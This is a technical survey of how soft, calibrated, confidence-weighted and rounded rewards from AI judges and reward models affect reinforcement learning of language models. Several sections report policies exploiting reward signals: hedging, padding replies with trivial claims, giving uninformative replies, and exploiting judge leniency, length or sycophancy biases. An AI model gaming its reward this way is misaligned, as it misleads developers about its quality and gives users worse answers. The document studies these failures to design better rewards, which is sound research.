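Reading token probabilities also helps with judges that use only a few values on a scale. *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) switched to the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" because Llama 3 70B mostly returned 0, 0.5 or 1 when asked for scores between 0 and 1.

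A judge's confidence is harder to read from token probabilities when grades have several digits. When a judge writes "3.8", the probability of the token "3" covers every score that starts with 3. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) has the judge choose among whole grades and recovers the decimals from their probabilities. If the judge gives 4 a probability of 0.8 and 3 a probability of 0.2, the expected score is 3.8.

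*RLPR* (2025) uses no judge. The policy writes its reasoning, and the reward is computed from the probabilities the policy then gives to the tokens of a reference answer. A reward based on their product would fall sharply because of a single unexpected synonym. For three tokens at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the geometric mean is 0.20 and the ordinary average is 0.60. RLPR uses the ordinary average because it tracks answer quality better, although it is not the probability of the whole answer.

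### A judge calibrated before training

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* tests whether a judge's probability can replace an answer key in mathematics. The judge is a language model with about 26 billion parameters and an added component that outputs probabilities for a list of options, in this case "correct" and "incorrect". It reads a problem and a reply, but no reference answer. Researchers at FuturixAI, which built the judge, ran the study.

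Two corrections turn the judge's output into a reward. Language models tend to favour an option because of its place in the list, so the researchers ask the question in both orders and average the results. If "correct" gets 0.8 when it comes first and 0.6 when it comes second, the average p is 0.7. They then apply a formula with two fitted parameters, a and b:

r = σ( a · ln(p / (1 − p)) + b )

The function σ turns log-odds back into a probability. The researchers fitted a and b to 1,024 replies from other models, labelled right or wrong, and kept them fixed during training. With a = 1.036 and b = −0.556, a p of 0.7 becomes a reward of 0.58.

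This formula never changes the order of two replies, because a higher p always gives a higher r. It does change the distances between rewards, which mattered here because the researchers used a form of GRPO that doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. With a pass/fail reward, the formula would only move the cutoff, so requiring an r above 0.5 would mean requiring a p above 0.63.

They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, for 100 steps on 5,584 problems, changing only the reward. MATH500, a set of 500 test problems, gave these results:

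| Reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No training | 72.2% |
| Random | 72.8% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5% |
| FuturixAI's judge | 76.8% |
| Answer key | 76.9% |

The random reward rules out the possibility that any training would have produced the gain. This is a concern with Qwen models because other researchers have found that they can improve with random rewards.

The 1.3-point lead over the ordinary judge is not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 3.1. Each reward had only one training run, and testing the same model twice gave scores almost a point apart. The ordinary judge used the same underlying model and averaging over orders, and had its own fitted a and b. The comparison therefore tests FuturixAI's added component and does not measure the value of calibration, since no run used an uncalibrated judge.

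The two judges differed more clearly in how well their rewards matched the truth. The study sorts replies into ten bands by reward and compares the average reward in each band with the share of correct replies. The average difference, called the expected calibration error, was 0.074 for FuturixAI's judge and 0.141 for the ordinary one. Both judges' rewards were too low on average. One reason the better judge gained so little is that in 57% of groups all eight replies were right or all eight were wrong, so there were no right replies to rank above wrong ones.

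### Where the calibration failed

The researchers also trained on only the 1,758 problems that the untrained model solved in at most three of eight attempts. On these, the judge's probabilities were too high, averaging 0.28 when only 17% of answers were correct. Of the answers used to fit the correction's parameters, a and b, 36% were correct. The policy did better than that on most of the full problem set, where the judge's probabilities were too low, and worse on the hard problems. A fixed correction that suits one success rate will become less accurate as the policy improves or the problems change.

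The judge's calibration also depends on the subject. Before the correction, answers that the judge rated above 0.9 were correct 94% of the time on one set of general knowledge questions but only 74% on programming tasks. Refitting a and b on 100 labelled programming answers lowered the calibration error on programming tasks from 0.142 to 0.090.

After 50 steps on the hard problems, the policy trained with the judge alone scored 74.1% on MATH500, compared with 75.3% for the policy trained with the answer key. That difference isn't significant either. The judge's rewards in this run included partial credit for sound steps before the first error.

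None of the runs used a thresholded version of the judge. The closest evidence is a check on the hard problems, in which the judge recognised 65% of correct answers at a cutoff of 0.5. It also rated about 10% of wrong answers as correct, apparently at the same cutoff. A pass/fail reward with those rates would average 0.65 for correct answers and 0.10 for wrong ones, a gap of 0.55. The soft reward used in the runs averaged 0.73 and 0.41, a gap of 0.32, though some of the 0.41 was deliberate partial credit. These averages can't show which reward would have trained the better policy, but they give no reason to assume the soft one would have.

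### Weighting judges by confidence

With several judges, confidence can also determine how much each one counts. Liu and colleagues had two judges rate each reply from 1 to 5 against the whole rubric. For judge j, they calculated the expected rating Eⱼ and the variance Varⱼ from the probabilities of the five ratings, then set

confidence cⱼ = 1 / (1 + Varⱼ)

reward = (1/5) · Σ cⱼEⱼ / Σ cⱼ

Suppose one judge puts all its probability on a rating of 4, and another splits its probability evenly between 1 and 5. The first has a variance of 0 and a confidence of 1. The second has an expected rating of 3, a variance of 4 and a confidence of 0.2. The weighted rating is (4 + 0.2 × 3) / 1.2 = 3.83, compared with 3.5 for a plain average, and the reward is 0.77.

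The method also drops replies on which the judges disagree strongly. Disagreement is the difference between the highest and lowest ratings, divided by the length of the scale:

d = (highest rating − lowest rating) / 4

If d exceeds a limit τ, the reply's reward becomes the average reward of the group's remaining replies. GRPO then neither reinforces nor discourages that reply.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on medical prompts with τ at 0.30 and tested it on the English part of HealthBench, where the untrained model scored 0.257:

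| Judges | Reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Its rating | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Its rating | 0.338 |
| Both | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| Both | Confidence weighting and dropping | 0.364 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1 | Plain average and dropping | 0.347 |

Confidence weighting alone did slightly worse than either judge, and the scores rose only when Liu and colleagues added dropping. One of their examples, from later runs with a newer DeepSeek model, suggests why. A rubric required the reply to say that nobody should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, but the reply said that overriding it could be justified. GPT-4o mini rated it 4.99 and DeepSeek 1.96. An average of 4.99 requires nearly all the probability to be on 5, so GPT-4o mini's confidence was at least 0.96. The weighted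 rating would have been about 3.5 or higher, a fairly good score for a reply that broke an essential rule. But d was 0.76, so the method dropped it.

Weighting rewards by the judge's confidence reduces the effect of uncertain judgments, but not of confident mistakes. A second judge can expose those mistakes if it doesn't make them too. In the later runs, GPT-4o mini rated 99.6% of the dropped replies higher than the other judge did, so most of the disagreement came from its leniency.

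Dropping cases where the judges disagree can also let a dangerous reply go unpenalized if one judge correctly flags the danger and the other misses it. Liu and colleagues warn that this could happen with safety problems.

### How much of the gain came from soft ratings

Liu and colleagues compared whole-number ratings with confidence-weighted expected ratings, using the same two judges and dropping in both cases. Whole-number ratings scored 0.295 and expected ratings 0.364. The scale probably changed too, since their settings list 1 to 10 for whole-number ratings and 1 to 5 for expected ones, so rounding may not explain the whole difference. In another run, GPT-4o mini supplied whole-number ratings from 1 to 5 and DeepSeek only identified disagreements. That policy scored 0.342, only 0.022 below the result for expected ratings, which leaves a much smaller difference that using expected ratings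 could explain.

Chance may also have played a large part. When Liu and colleagues varied τ on half of the test prompts, the score was 0.235 at τ = 0.25, 0.365 at τ = 0.30 and 0.337 at τ = 0.35. Such a small change in τ alone is unlikely to lower the score by 13 points. Picking the best of several noisy runs tends to overstate how good that run is, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. The chosen policy did score 0.362 on the other half of the prompts, which rules out a lucky set of prompts as the explanation, but the training run itself may still have been lucky.

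On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the combined method scored 0.412 and the best single judge scored 0.406, with five training runs for each version. This difference isn't significant.

### Judges read through their hidden states

A model's answer may not reflect everything its internal calculations contain. As a language model processes text, it represents each token as a list of numbers called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained on these lists:

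p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the hidden state of the last token of the judging prompt, and the training data determine the weights w and the constant b. The language model itself doesn't change.

*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares ways of reading the same model's judgement on science rubrics, using GPT-4o's labels as the standard. With Qwen3-1.7B, written verdicts had an F1 score of 0.443, answer-token probabilities thresholded at 0.5 had 0.449, and a probe had 0.835. The written verdicts were mostly too lenient. In one case, the model passed a reply that named nuclear fusion as the source of a star's energy but left out the explanation the criterion required.

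The researchers then trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, using either the probe's probabilities or an 8B model's written verdicts as the reward. GPT-4o scored the resulting policies on 100 questions:

| Reward | Policy's score |
|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.232 |
| 0.6B judge, probe | 0.562 |
| 1.7B judge, probe | 0.643 |
| 4B judge, probe | 0.588 |
| 8B judge, probe | 0.506 |
| 8B judge, verdicts | 0.594 |

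The main comparison is 0.643 for the 1.7B probe against 0.594 for the larger judge. The 95% intervals overlap heavily (0.573–0.708 and 0.523–0.662), and each reward had only one training run. The probe has a clearer advantage in computing time, since the larger judge needed 10.7 times as much.

This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of soft outputs. The two judges differ in size, and only the probe was trained on GPT-4o's labels, which gives it an advantage when GPT-4o also scores the policies. Testing the effect of rounding would require a run with the same probe and a threshold on its output, and there was no such run.

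The two 8B judges allow a closer comparison because they share a language model, and the probabilities did worse than the verdicts. The 8B probe was the most accurate of the four probes on a fixed set of replies. But in eight groups sampled late in training, it scored every reply above 0.95, with an average standard deviation of 0.0005 within groups. The verdicts still varied, with a standard deviation of 0.102. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) warns that such saturated scores give GRPO almost no ranking to learn from. GRPO usually divides by the standard deviation, which can also magnify differences this small. One policy trained with the 8B probe produced an answer full of repeated stray formatting, which GPT-4o scored at 0.

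### One judgement turned into different rewards

A pilot experiment in *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026) did change only the form of the reward. A teacher model makes a judgement of each reply, modelled on the Turing test, with a probability p. The policy trained on arithmetic problems from GSM8K and programming tasks from KodCode. These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

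| Reward | Arithmetic | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ln p | 21.0 | 5.7 | 13.3 |
| p | 17.7 | 0.3 | 9.0 |
| 1 if p is above 0.5, otherwise 0 | 11.7 | 3.0 | 7.3 |

Rounding gave the smallest average gain, but it did better than the plain probability on programming. With one run per reward and about 300 test problems per subject, neither result is certain. In the safety experiments with the Jev judge by Lee and colleagues, which also changed only the threshold, the probability did better. The comparison of binary and soft rewards with a reference answer was inconclusive.

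Taking the logarithm of p keeps replies in the same order but changes the spacing between them. Suppose four replies have probabilities of 0.9, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. If these are used directly as rewards, the last three are almost equal. Their logarithms are −0.1, −2.3, −4.6 and −6.9, so the policy gets a clear signal even among poor replies. This helps if the gap between 0.01 and 0.001 reflects a real difference between the replies, but otherwise it magnifies the judge's errors.

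### Half done or no idea

An expected score is an average over grades, so it can't show how sure the judge was. The partial credit in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* has the same weakness. The judge gives a probability q to each step being the first error, and to there being no error. For a solution with n steps, the credit depends on the expected share of steps before the first error:

progress = q(no error) + Σ q(step k) · (k − 1)/n

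If the judge puts all its probability on the first error in a four-step solution being at step 3, which would make the solution half right, progress is 0.5. Progress is also 0.5 if the judge splits its probability evenly between no error and an error at step 1, which would make the solution either completely right or wrong from the start.

Robotics researchers have deliberately used this overlap. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) shows a vision-language model a video of a robot up to some moment, with a statement that the robot completes its task, and uses the log-probability of the word "True" as the robot's progress score. On videos of successful attempts, this score rose steadily with time. Its rank correlation with frame order was 0.942 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.316 when the same model wrote progress estimates as numbers. When the researchers used the scores to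 give some demonstrations more weight in training, a robot arm did better on all six test tasks.

The method works because a half-finished task usually looks unfinished. But the question put to the judge is whether the task is complete, not how much of it is done, so a robot that has nearly finished may get the same score as one that has finished behind an obstacle, where the camera can't confirm it. Chen and colleagues note that scores can be noisy when a task depends on small objects or precise alignment.

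A judge can also give an intermediate answer because the question doesn't apply. In *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, Llama 3 70B sometimes had to decide whether a reply about cybercrime followed a rule about animal protection, and its probabilities fluctuated. The paper therefore used P(Yes) − P(No) as the score, which puts an undecided answer at 0. But the two probabilities add up to 1, so the score equals 2P(Yes) − 1, and an irrelevant rule can still get the same score as a half-followed one. Separating them requires a "not applicable" option or a second number for confidence.

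### Penalties and abstention

The simplest penalty for uncertainty subtracts λ times the standard deviation from the expected score, much as some robot planners add such a penalty to the cost of a pixel.

A judge can also abstain, in which case the reply gets the average reward of the others in its group, as with Liu and colleagues' dropped replies. Suppose the judge is certain that three replies deserve 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and is evenly split between 0 and 1 on a fourth:

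| Treatment of the fourth reply | Its reward | Group average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 0.5 | 0.575 | −0.075 |
| Penalty with λ = 1 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 |
| Abstention | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

If the judge is certain that a reply deserves 0.5, the penalty leaves its reward at 0.5, so the penalty distinguishes a half-done reply from one the judge can't assess. It also teaches the policy to avoid replies that are hard to judge. That is useful if the policy has found a gap in the judge's knowledge, but harmful if the reply is just unusual. Abstention avoids this harm, but the policy learns nothing from the reply.

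A penalty can target unfamiliarity instead of ambiguity. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) penalises uncertainty about the reward model itself, which is greater for replies that the training data cover poorly. It chooses among candidate replies using an estimate of the lowest plausible reward for each. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) describes a way to estimate uncertainty from ambiguity and from unfamiliarity separately, and proposes consulting a stronger, more expensive judge in uncertain cases.

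In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) reduces the reward when several value estimates disagree or when annotators do. This cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in small grid worlds. But the annotators were simulated, and the method assumes that the reward's errors are larger where uncertainty is higher, which is often untrue of judges. If GPT-4o mini had been the only judge, a penalty would have barely lowered the reward for the reply about bone marrow.

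A judge needs a measure of its uncertainty to decide when to abstain. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes the usual measures, which are how widely probability is spread across the possible answers and how consistent the judge's verdicts are when repeated. These measures correlate with accuracy but don't guarantee it.

The policy can abstain too, if "I don't know" earns some credit. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) tried this with judges that had no reference answers, and found that a lenient judge undermines the incentive to abstain. Suppose "I don't know" earns 0.85 and the policy has a 70% chance of being right. If the judge passes every correct answer and 60% of wrong ones, guessing earns 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 on average, so the policy should guess. If the judge passes only 10% of wrong answers, guessing earns 0.73 and the policy should abstain.

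In one pair of runs with the same judge, the policy trained with a credit of 0.85 abstained on 17% of questions and answered 33% wrongly. Setting a much stricter threshold for a pass, instead of raising the credit, increased abstentions to 63% and reduced wrong answers to 4%. Correct answers also fell, from 50% to 33%.

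## When rounding a reward reduces exploitation

Rounding can help when equally good replies get different scores. Suppose someone asks who won the men's singles at Wimbledon in 2023. "Carlos Alcaraz" and "It was Carlos Alcaraz" are both right and equally useful, but a reward model, which learns to score replies from examples of what people preferred, might give them 21.3 and 22.1. If these two replies form a group, GRPO turns their scores into −1 and +1, as it would for a wrong answer and a right one, so the policy learns to write "It was".

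Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) call this oversensitivity in *Discretizing Reward Models*. A single such difference in score is harmless, but the differences often follow a pattern that a policy can learn. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues found in *One Bias After Another* that five high-quality reward models still had biases involving length, sycophancy and overconfidence, and biases towards the styles of particular models. If longer replies score slightly higher on every prompt, the policy will learn to write longer replies. A pass/fail reward doesn't increase with extra length once the reply passes.

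### Separating good from bad without ranking equals

Viswanathan and colleagues judge a reward by two measures. Let u be a reply's true quality, r its reward, and ε a tolerance below which a difference in reward doesn't count:

discriminative ability = P( r(a) − r(b) > ε, given that u(a) > u(b) )

specificity = P( |r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b) )

Oversensitivity is 1 minus specificity. A test in which a reward model picks the better of two replies measures only discriminative ability, so a very oversensitive model can score perfectly.

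Under some conditions, a cutoff makes both measures perfect. Suppose every reply is either bad (quality 0) or good (quality 1), and its reward equals its quality plus an error that is equally likely to fall anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

1. Bad replies score between −0.5 and 0.5 and good ones between 0.5 and 1.5. Every good reply outscores every bad one, so with ε at 0 the discriminative ability is perfect.
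2. Two good replies almost never get the same score. Even with a tolerance of 0.1, their scores differ by more than that in 81% of pairs, so specificity is only 19%.
3. A cutoff at 0.5 gives every good reply 1 and every bad reply 0. Discriminative ability stays perfect, and specificity rises to 100%.

The argument also holds for any finite number of quality levels if each cutoff is halfway between adjacent levels and the error is always smaller than half the gap between them. But if the cutoff is at 0.8 instead of 0.5, 30% of good replies fail, and two good replies get different rewards 42% of the time.

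Real errors have no such limit. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore repeat the analysis with normally distributed errors, where some good replies score below some bad ones. If the gap between good and bad is twice the standard deviation of the error, their formulas give these results with ε at 0:

| | Full score | Cutoff halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Good reply ranked above bad | 92.1% | 70.8% |
| Good and bad reply tied | 0% | 26.7% |
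| Bad reply ranked above good | 7.9% | 2.5% |
| Two equally good replies tied | 0% | 73.3% |

The cutoff removes about two thirds of the wrong rankings, but also about a quarter of the right ones. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the average of discriminative ability and specificity is always higher with the cutoff than with the full score, for any tolerance smaller than the gap. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the reward model becomes perfect.

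That average is a lenient standard, because a reward that gave every reply the same number would average 50% (100% specificity and 0% discriminative ability) even though the policy could learn nothing from it. In the example above, with a tolerance of a tenth of the gap, the full score averages only 51%, although it ranks most good replies above bad ones. Training a policy is the only way to find out whether the gain in specificity is worth the loss in discriminative ability.

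### Grouping scores that are probably equal

A real reward model doesn't come with known quality levels or cutoffs. The method that Viswanathan and colleagues propose, reward clustering, finds them separately for each group of replies to a prompt:

1. Score each reply four times with a random 2% of the reward model's units switched off, and calculate how much its score varies. This is the dropout technique that Toubeh and Tokekar used on aerial photographs.
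2. For each pair of replies, estimate the probability that their scores really lie within a distance Δ of each other.
3. Merge replies into clusters in which every pair has a probability above a limit p*.
4. Rank the clusters by average score and use the ranks, which are whole numbers, as rewards.

If d is the difference between two scores and s² the sum of their variances, the probability in the second step is

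P = Φ( (Δ − d) / s ) − Φ( (−Δ − d) / s )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. For two of the four reward models they tested, Skywork V1 and V2, Δ was 10 and p* was 0.8. They chose such values using 13 handwritten prompts. The method added 15% to training time.

The measured uncertainty affects the result in an unexpected direction. Suppose two replies score 22 and 18:

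| Standard deviation of each score | Chance that the scores are within 10 | Result | Chance that the first really scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 92% | Merged | 83% |
| 6 | 71% | Kept apart | 68% |

The method merges replies when there is high confidence that they are about equal, so greater uncertainty keeps them separate. With p* above 0.5, extra uncertainty can never cause a merger. A method meant to suppress doubtful rankings would do the opposite, merging the replies in the second row and separating those in the first. Most of the rounding therefore comes from the fixed distance Δ, while the uncertainty estimate limits it. This may be why using 3 or 12 dropout passes instead of 4 barely changed the results.

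Viswanathan and colleagues first tried the method on a set of prompts from the benchmark RewardBench 2, many of which have several equally good replies. They used a tolerance of 10% of the spread in scores for each prompt:

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Clustered | Specificity, raw | Clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
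| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

Clustering looks much worse on the benchmark's own, stricter measure, which is the share of prompts on which every good reply outscores every bad one. With clustering, that share fell from 99% to 75% for Skywork V1 and from 83% to 35% for GRM. A pass/fail cutoff at the median score was worse still, with a discriminative ability of only 66% to 68%. This cutoff passes about half the replies to every prompt, however many are good.

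### Training with clustered scores

Viswanathan and colleagues tested whether a policy would learn spurious differences by planting one in the reward models' training data. They trained the reward models on pairs of replies to prompts with precise instructions. In most pairs, only the preferred reply followed the instructions. In the remaining 10% or 20%, both replies were equally correct, and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

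Policies trained on the raw scores first improved at following instructions, then got worse. The decline was larger with 20% hedging pairs. On one riddle, the policy's answer went from "possibly a nightclub" to a reply with "possibly" in most of its sentences. With clustered scores, the policy hedged less and kept its accuracy, and its answer to the riddle stopped changing after step 64. Clipping the most extreme 20% of scores, another simple remedy, worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

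They then used the four existing reward models to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small language model, without checking any answers during training. They varied the KL penalty, which charges the policy for moving away from the original model, and trained three policies for each setting. The untrained model solved 47.2% of the problems in MATH. These are average results after training with three of the reward models:

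| Reward model | KL penalty | Raw scores | Clustered scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Weak | 48.0% | 49.6% |
| Skywork V2 | Weak | 50.1% | 47.8% |
| GRM | Weak | 39.5% | 45.9% |
| Skywork V1 | Strong | 51.9% | 52.6% |
| Skywork V2 | Strong | 51.6% | 33.4% |
| GRM | Strong | 48.5% | 49.0% |

In the most favourable case, GRM with a weak penalty, clustering prevented most of the damage from training but still left the policy slightly worse than the untrained model. The 33.4% is low because one of the three policies answered the worked examples in its prompt instead of the question. Some policies trained on raw scores did the same.

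Clustering did better by more than one standard deviation in 10 of the 24 comparisons, including those on IFEval (a test of instruction following), GSM8K and MATH. Viswanathan and colleagues found no significant difference in the other 14. A difference of one standard deviation is weak evidence with three runs, but chance alone should have produced some clear losses as well as wins.

Clustering also changes the spacing of the rewards by replacing scores with ranks, so one reply with an extreme score can no longer dominate its group. No run tested ranking without merging, so part of the improvement may have come from the ranking.

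### Removing a grade that judges apply inconsistently

The same reasoning applies to a judge's grades. StepFun, a Chinese AI company, trained an agent to write research reports and at first had judges mark each criterion as fully, partially or not satisfied, worth 1, 0.5 and 0. According to *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report*, both the agreement between different judges and their agreement with human experts were lower for "partially satisfied". StepFun kept the three grades but changed what they earned:

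| Judge's grade | Desirable feature | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Fully satisfied | 1 | 1 |
| Partially satisfied | 0 | 1 |
| Not satisfied | 0 | 0 |

Criteria for faults have negative weights, so a 1 in the last column lowers the reward. A reply that only partly succeeds on a criterion gets no credit, and a reply that partly commits a fault gets the full penalty. For example, the painkiller reply that left out the explanation would get no credit for that criterion.

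Mahmoud and colleagues found that judges often pass half-met criteria when they can answer only true or false. A judge that can also give a middle grade can mark such a reply as incomplete, and the software can then count that grade as a fail.

But merging two grades doesn't remove all the disagreement. On a desirable feature, judges who are split between "partially" and "not satisfied" now give the same reward, but if they are split between "fully" and "partially", their rewards differ by 1 instead of 0.5. Low agreement on the middle grade doesn't show which split is more common, and it is not evidence that the stricter reward trains a better agent.

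### All-or-nothing rewards for factual accuracy

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) tested a strict reward for reducing false statements. Their software retrieves web documents relevant to the prompt, and a judge model, Qwen3-32B, compares the whole reply with them. The reward is 0 if the judge finds any contradiction and 1 otherwise. The main alternative, VeriScore, splits the reply into separate claims, and the reward is the share that the documents support.

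They trained Qwen3-8B with each reward. AlpacaEval, in the last column, uses a language model to judge the overall quality of replies:

| Reward | False claims in long replies | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7% |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2% |
| All or nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9% |

Using VeriScore as the reward made replies more accurate but less useful, because the policy could raise the share of supported claims by adding irrelevant facts or resorting to obvious statements. A reply with eight supported claims out of ten scores 0.8. Adding ten true but trivial claims raises the score to 0.9, since 18 of the 20 claims are then supported. Under the all-or-nothing reward, adding those claims does not increase the score as long as the false claims remain. In biographies, the policy trained with this reward cut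 the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the difference. When Chen and colleagues converted VeriScore to pass/fail with a cutoff of 0.5, the policy's replies still became less useful. That cutoff passes a reply with half its claims unsupported, and padding can still raise a reply's score above it. The closer comparison kept the same judge but had it rate factual accuracy from 0 to 10, and the policy learned to exploit the judge's preference for certain styles. This result favours the coarser reward, although the judge's task also changed, from finding a contradiction to rating the reply.

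A policy can also exploit the all-or-nothing reward, because a reply that claims almost nothing contains no false claims. With a KL penalty of 0.001, a policy learned to give very short, uninformative replies, and tripling the penalty prevented this. The reward also gives full credit for "I don't know", which probably explains part of the fall in wrong short answers. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the trained policy declined to answer 55% of the time.

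### An early case from video games

Two years before the work on clustering, *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made a similar argument about agents that play games. A vision-language model converted an instruction and a video of the agent's recent behaviour into lists of numbers, and the reward depended on how similar the lists were. The reward was often high for behaviour that didn't follow the instruction, such as doing two tasks in the wrong order. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents earned rewards even for falling off cliffs.

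Huang and colleagues compared the two kinds of error by building an artificial reward and either removing some of the correct rewards or adding small false ones elsewhere. The false rewards did more harm. Their remedy gives a reward of 1, only once, when the similarity exceeds a high cutoff. They used examples of success to set the cutoff so that a chosen share of genuine successes would pass. This limits how often successes go unrewarded, but not how often failures are rewarded.

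These are scores for agents trained with and without rewards from one such model, Pixl2R:

| Reward | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Minigrid | Crafter |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game's own reward only | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| With similarity rewards | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| With one-time pass/fail rewards | 0.137 | 31.2 | 10.7 |

The pass/fail reward helped greatly in Minigrid, a set of navigation puzzles, but not in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the score fell slightly. In Crafter, a survival game, the agent still did much worse than with no similarity reward. With a second model, the only large gain was again in Minigrid.

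The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. The usual similarity reward already had a threshold, but it gave rewards repeatedly above it, up to a cap. Giving the reward only once stops an agent from repeatedly collecting the same false reward, which may matter more than removing the finer scores. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks, where genuine rewards were extremely rare, may overstate the harm from false ones, and that credit for partial success can help an agent explore.

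### When a score difference is noise

The arguments for and against rounding concern different kinds of information. In the clustering experiments, the reward models gave scores without a probability of error, and many of the differences between scores were unrelated to quality. In the earlier worked examples, rounding the probability that a patch was lava or that a criterion was unmet hid a known risk of error from the optimizer.

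One score can contain both. Take the example with normal errors, where bad replies average 0, good ones average 1 and the standard deviation is 0.5. If good and bad replies are equally common, Bayes' rule converts a score into the probability that the reply is good:

| Score | Probability that the reply is good | Reward with a cutoff at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 60% | 1 |
| 1.2 | 94% | 1 |
| 1.4 | 97% | 1 |

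Ignoring the difference between 1.2 and 1.4 loses very little, but treating 0.6 like 1.2 hides a 40% chance that the reply is bad. Using the probability itself as the reward would work well in both cases, because it shrinks the gap between the two higher scores to 0.03 and keeps a gap of 0.34 between the two lower ones.

GRPO can undo that advantage because it divides by the standard deviation, which turns 0.94 and 0.97 into −1 and +1 in a group with only the two higher-scoring replies. Blackwell's theorem doesn't rule this out, since it covers only decision-makers who use the probability well. Rounding makes the two replies tie. Omitting the division, as in the form of GRPO that *Calibrated Decision Rewards* used, would keep the difference between them small without rounding.

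### Where the two arguments predict different results

The disagreement is clearest for groups in which every reply would pass. If the remaining score differences reflect quality, a soft reward should keep improving the policy after a rounded one has stopped. If they reflect style, the soft reward should make the policy worse, while the rounded one should leave it unchanged. Lee and colleagues' results with the Jev judge fit the quality explanation, and their results with the planted preference for hedging fit the style explanation.

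Before choosing a reward, a developer could test whether score differences among passing replies are noise or useful information by showing people pairs of these replies with different scores. If people prefer the higher-scoring reply about half the time, the difference is noise and rounding should be safe. If they prefer it much more often, rounding discards useful information. The developer would need to repeat the test during training, because a difference that reflects quality in the original model's replies may come to reflect style once the policy has learned to produce higher-scoring replies.

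The arguments also differ over replies near the cutoff. The proof that rounding is harmless assumes errors smaller than half the gap between quality levels, which rules out doubtful passes. When there are doubtful passes, a rounded reward does not reward the policy for improving on them, so it may settle on replies that only just satisfy the judge. This is less of a risk with clustering than with a fixed cutoff, because clustering can still rank a barely adequate reply below a clearly good one.

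Rounding should do worst where quality has no separate levels and the score measures it directly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, recommends continuous rewards when the score is the goal itself, and warns that when it isn't, a policy can raise the score without getting better. Its example of a safe continuous score is the overlap between the box a model draws around an object and the correct box, which is the area they share divided by the total area they cover.

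*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested pass/fail versions of that overlap score on photographs, with cutoffs at 0.5 and 0.75. Models trained on the two rounded rewards and on the continuous one exceeded an overlap of 0.5 equally often, about 78% of the time. At thresholds above its own cutoff, each rounded-reward model did worse than the continuous-reward model. Sampling more attempts per image didn't close the gap, because every box above the cutoff earned the same reward. The continuous-reward model was trained with a different algorithm, which may explain part of the difference.
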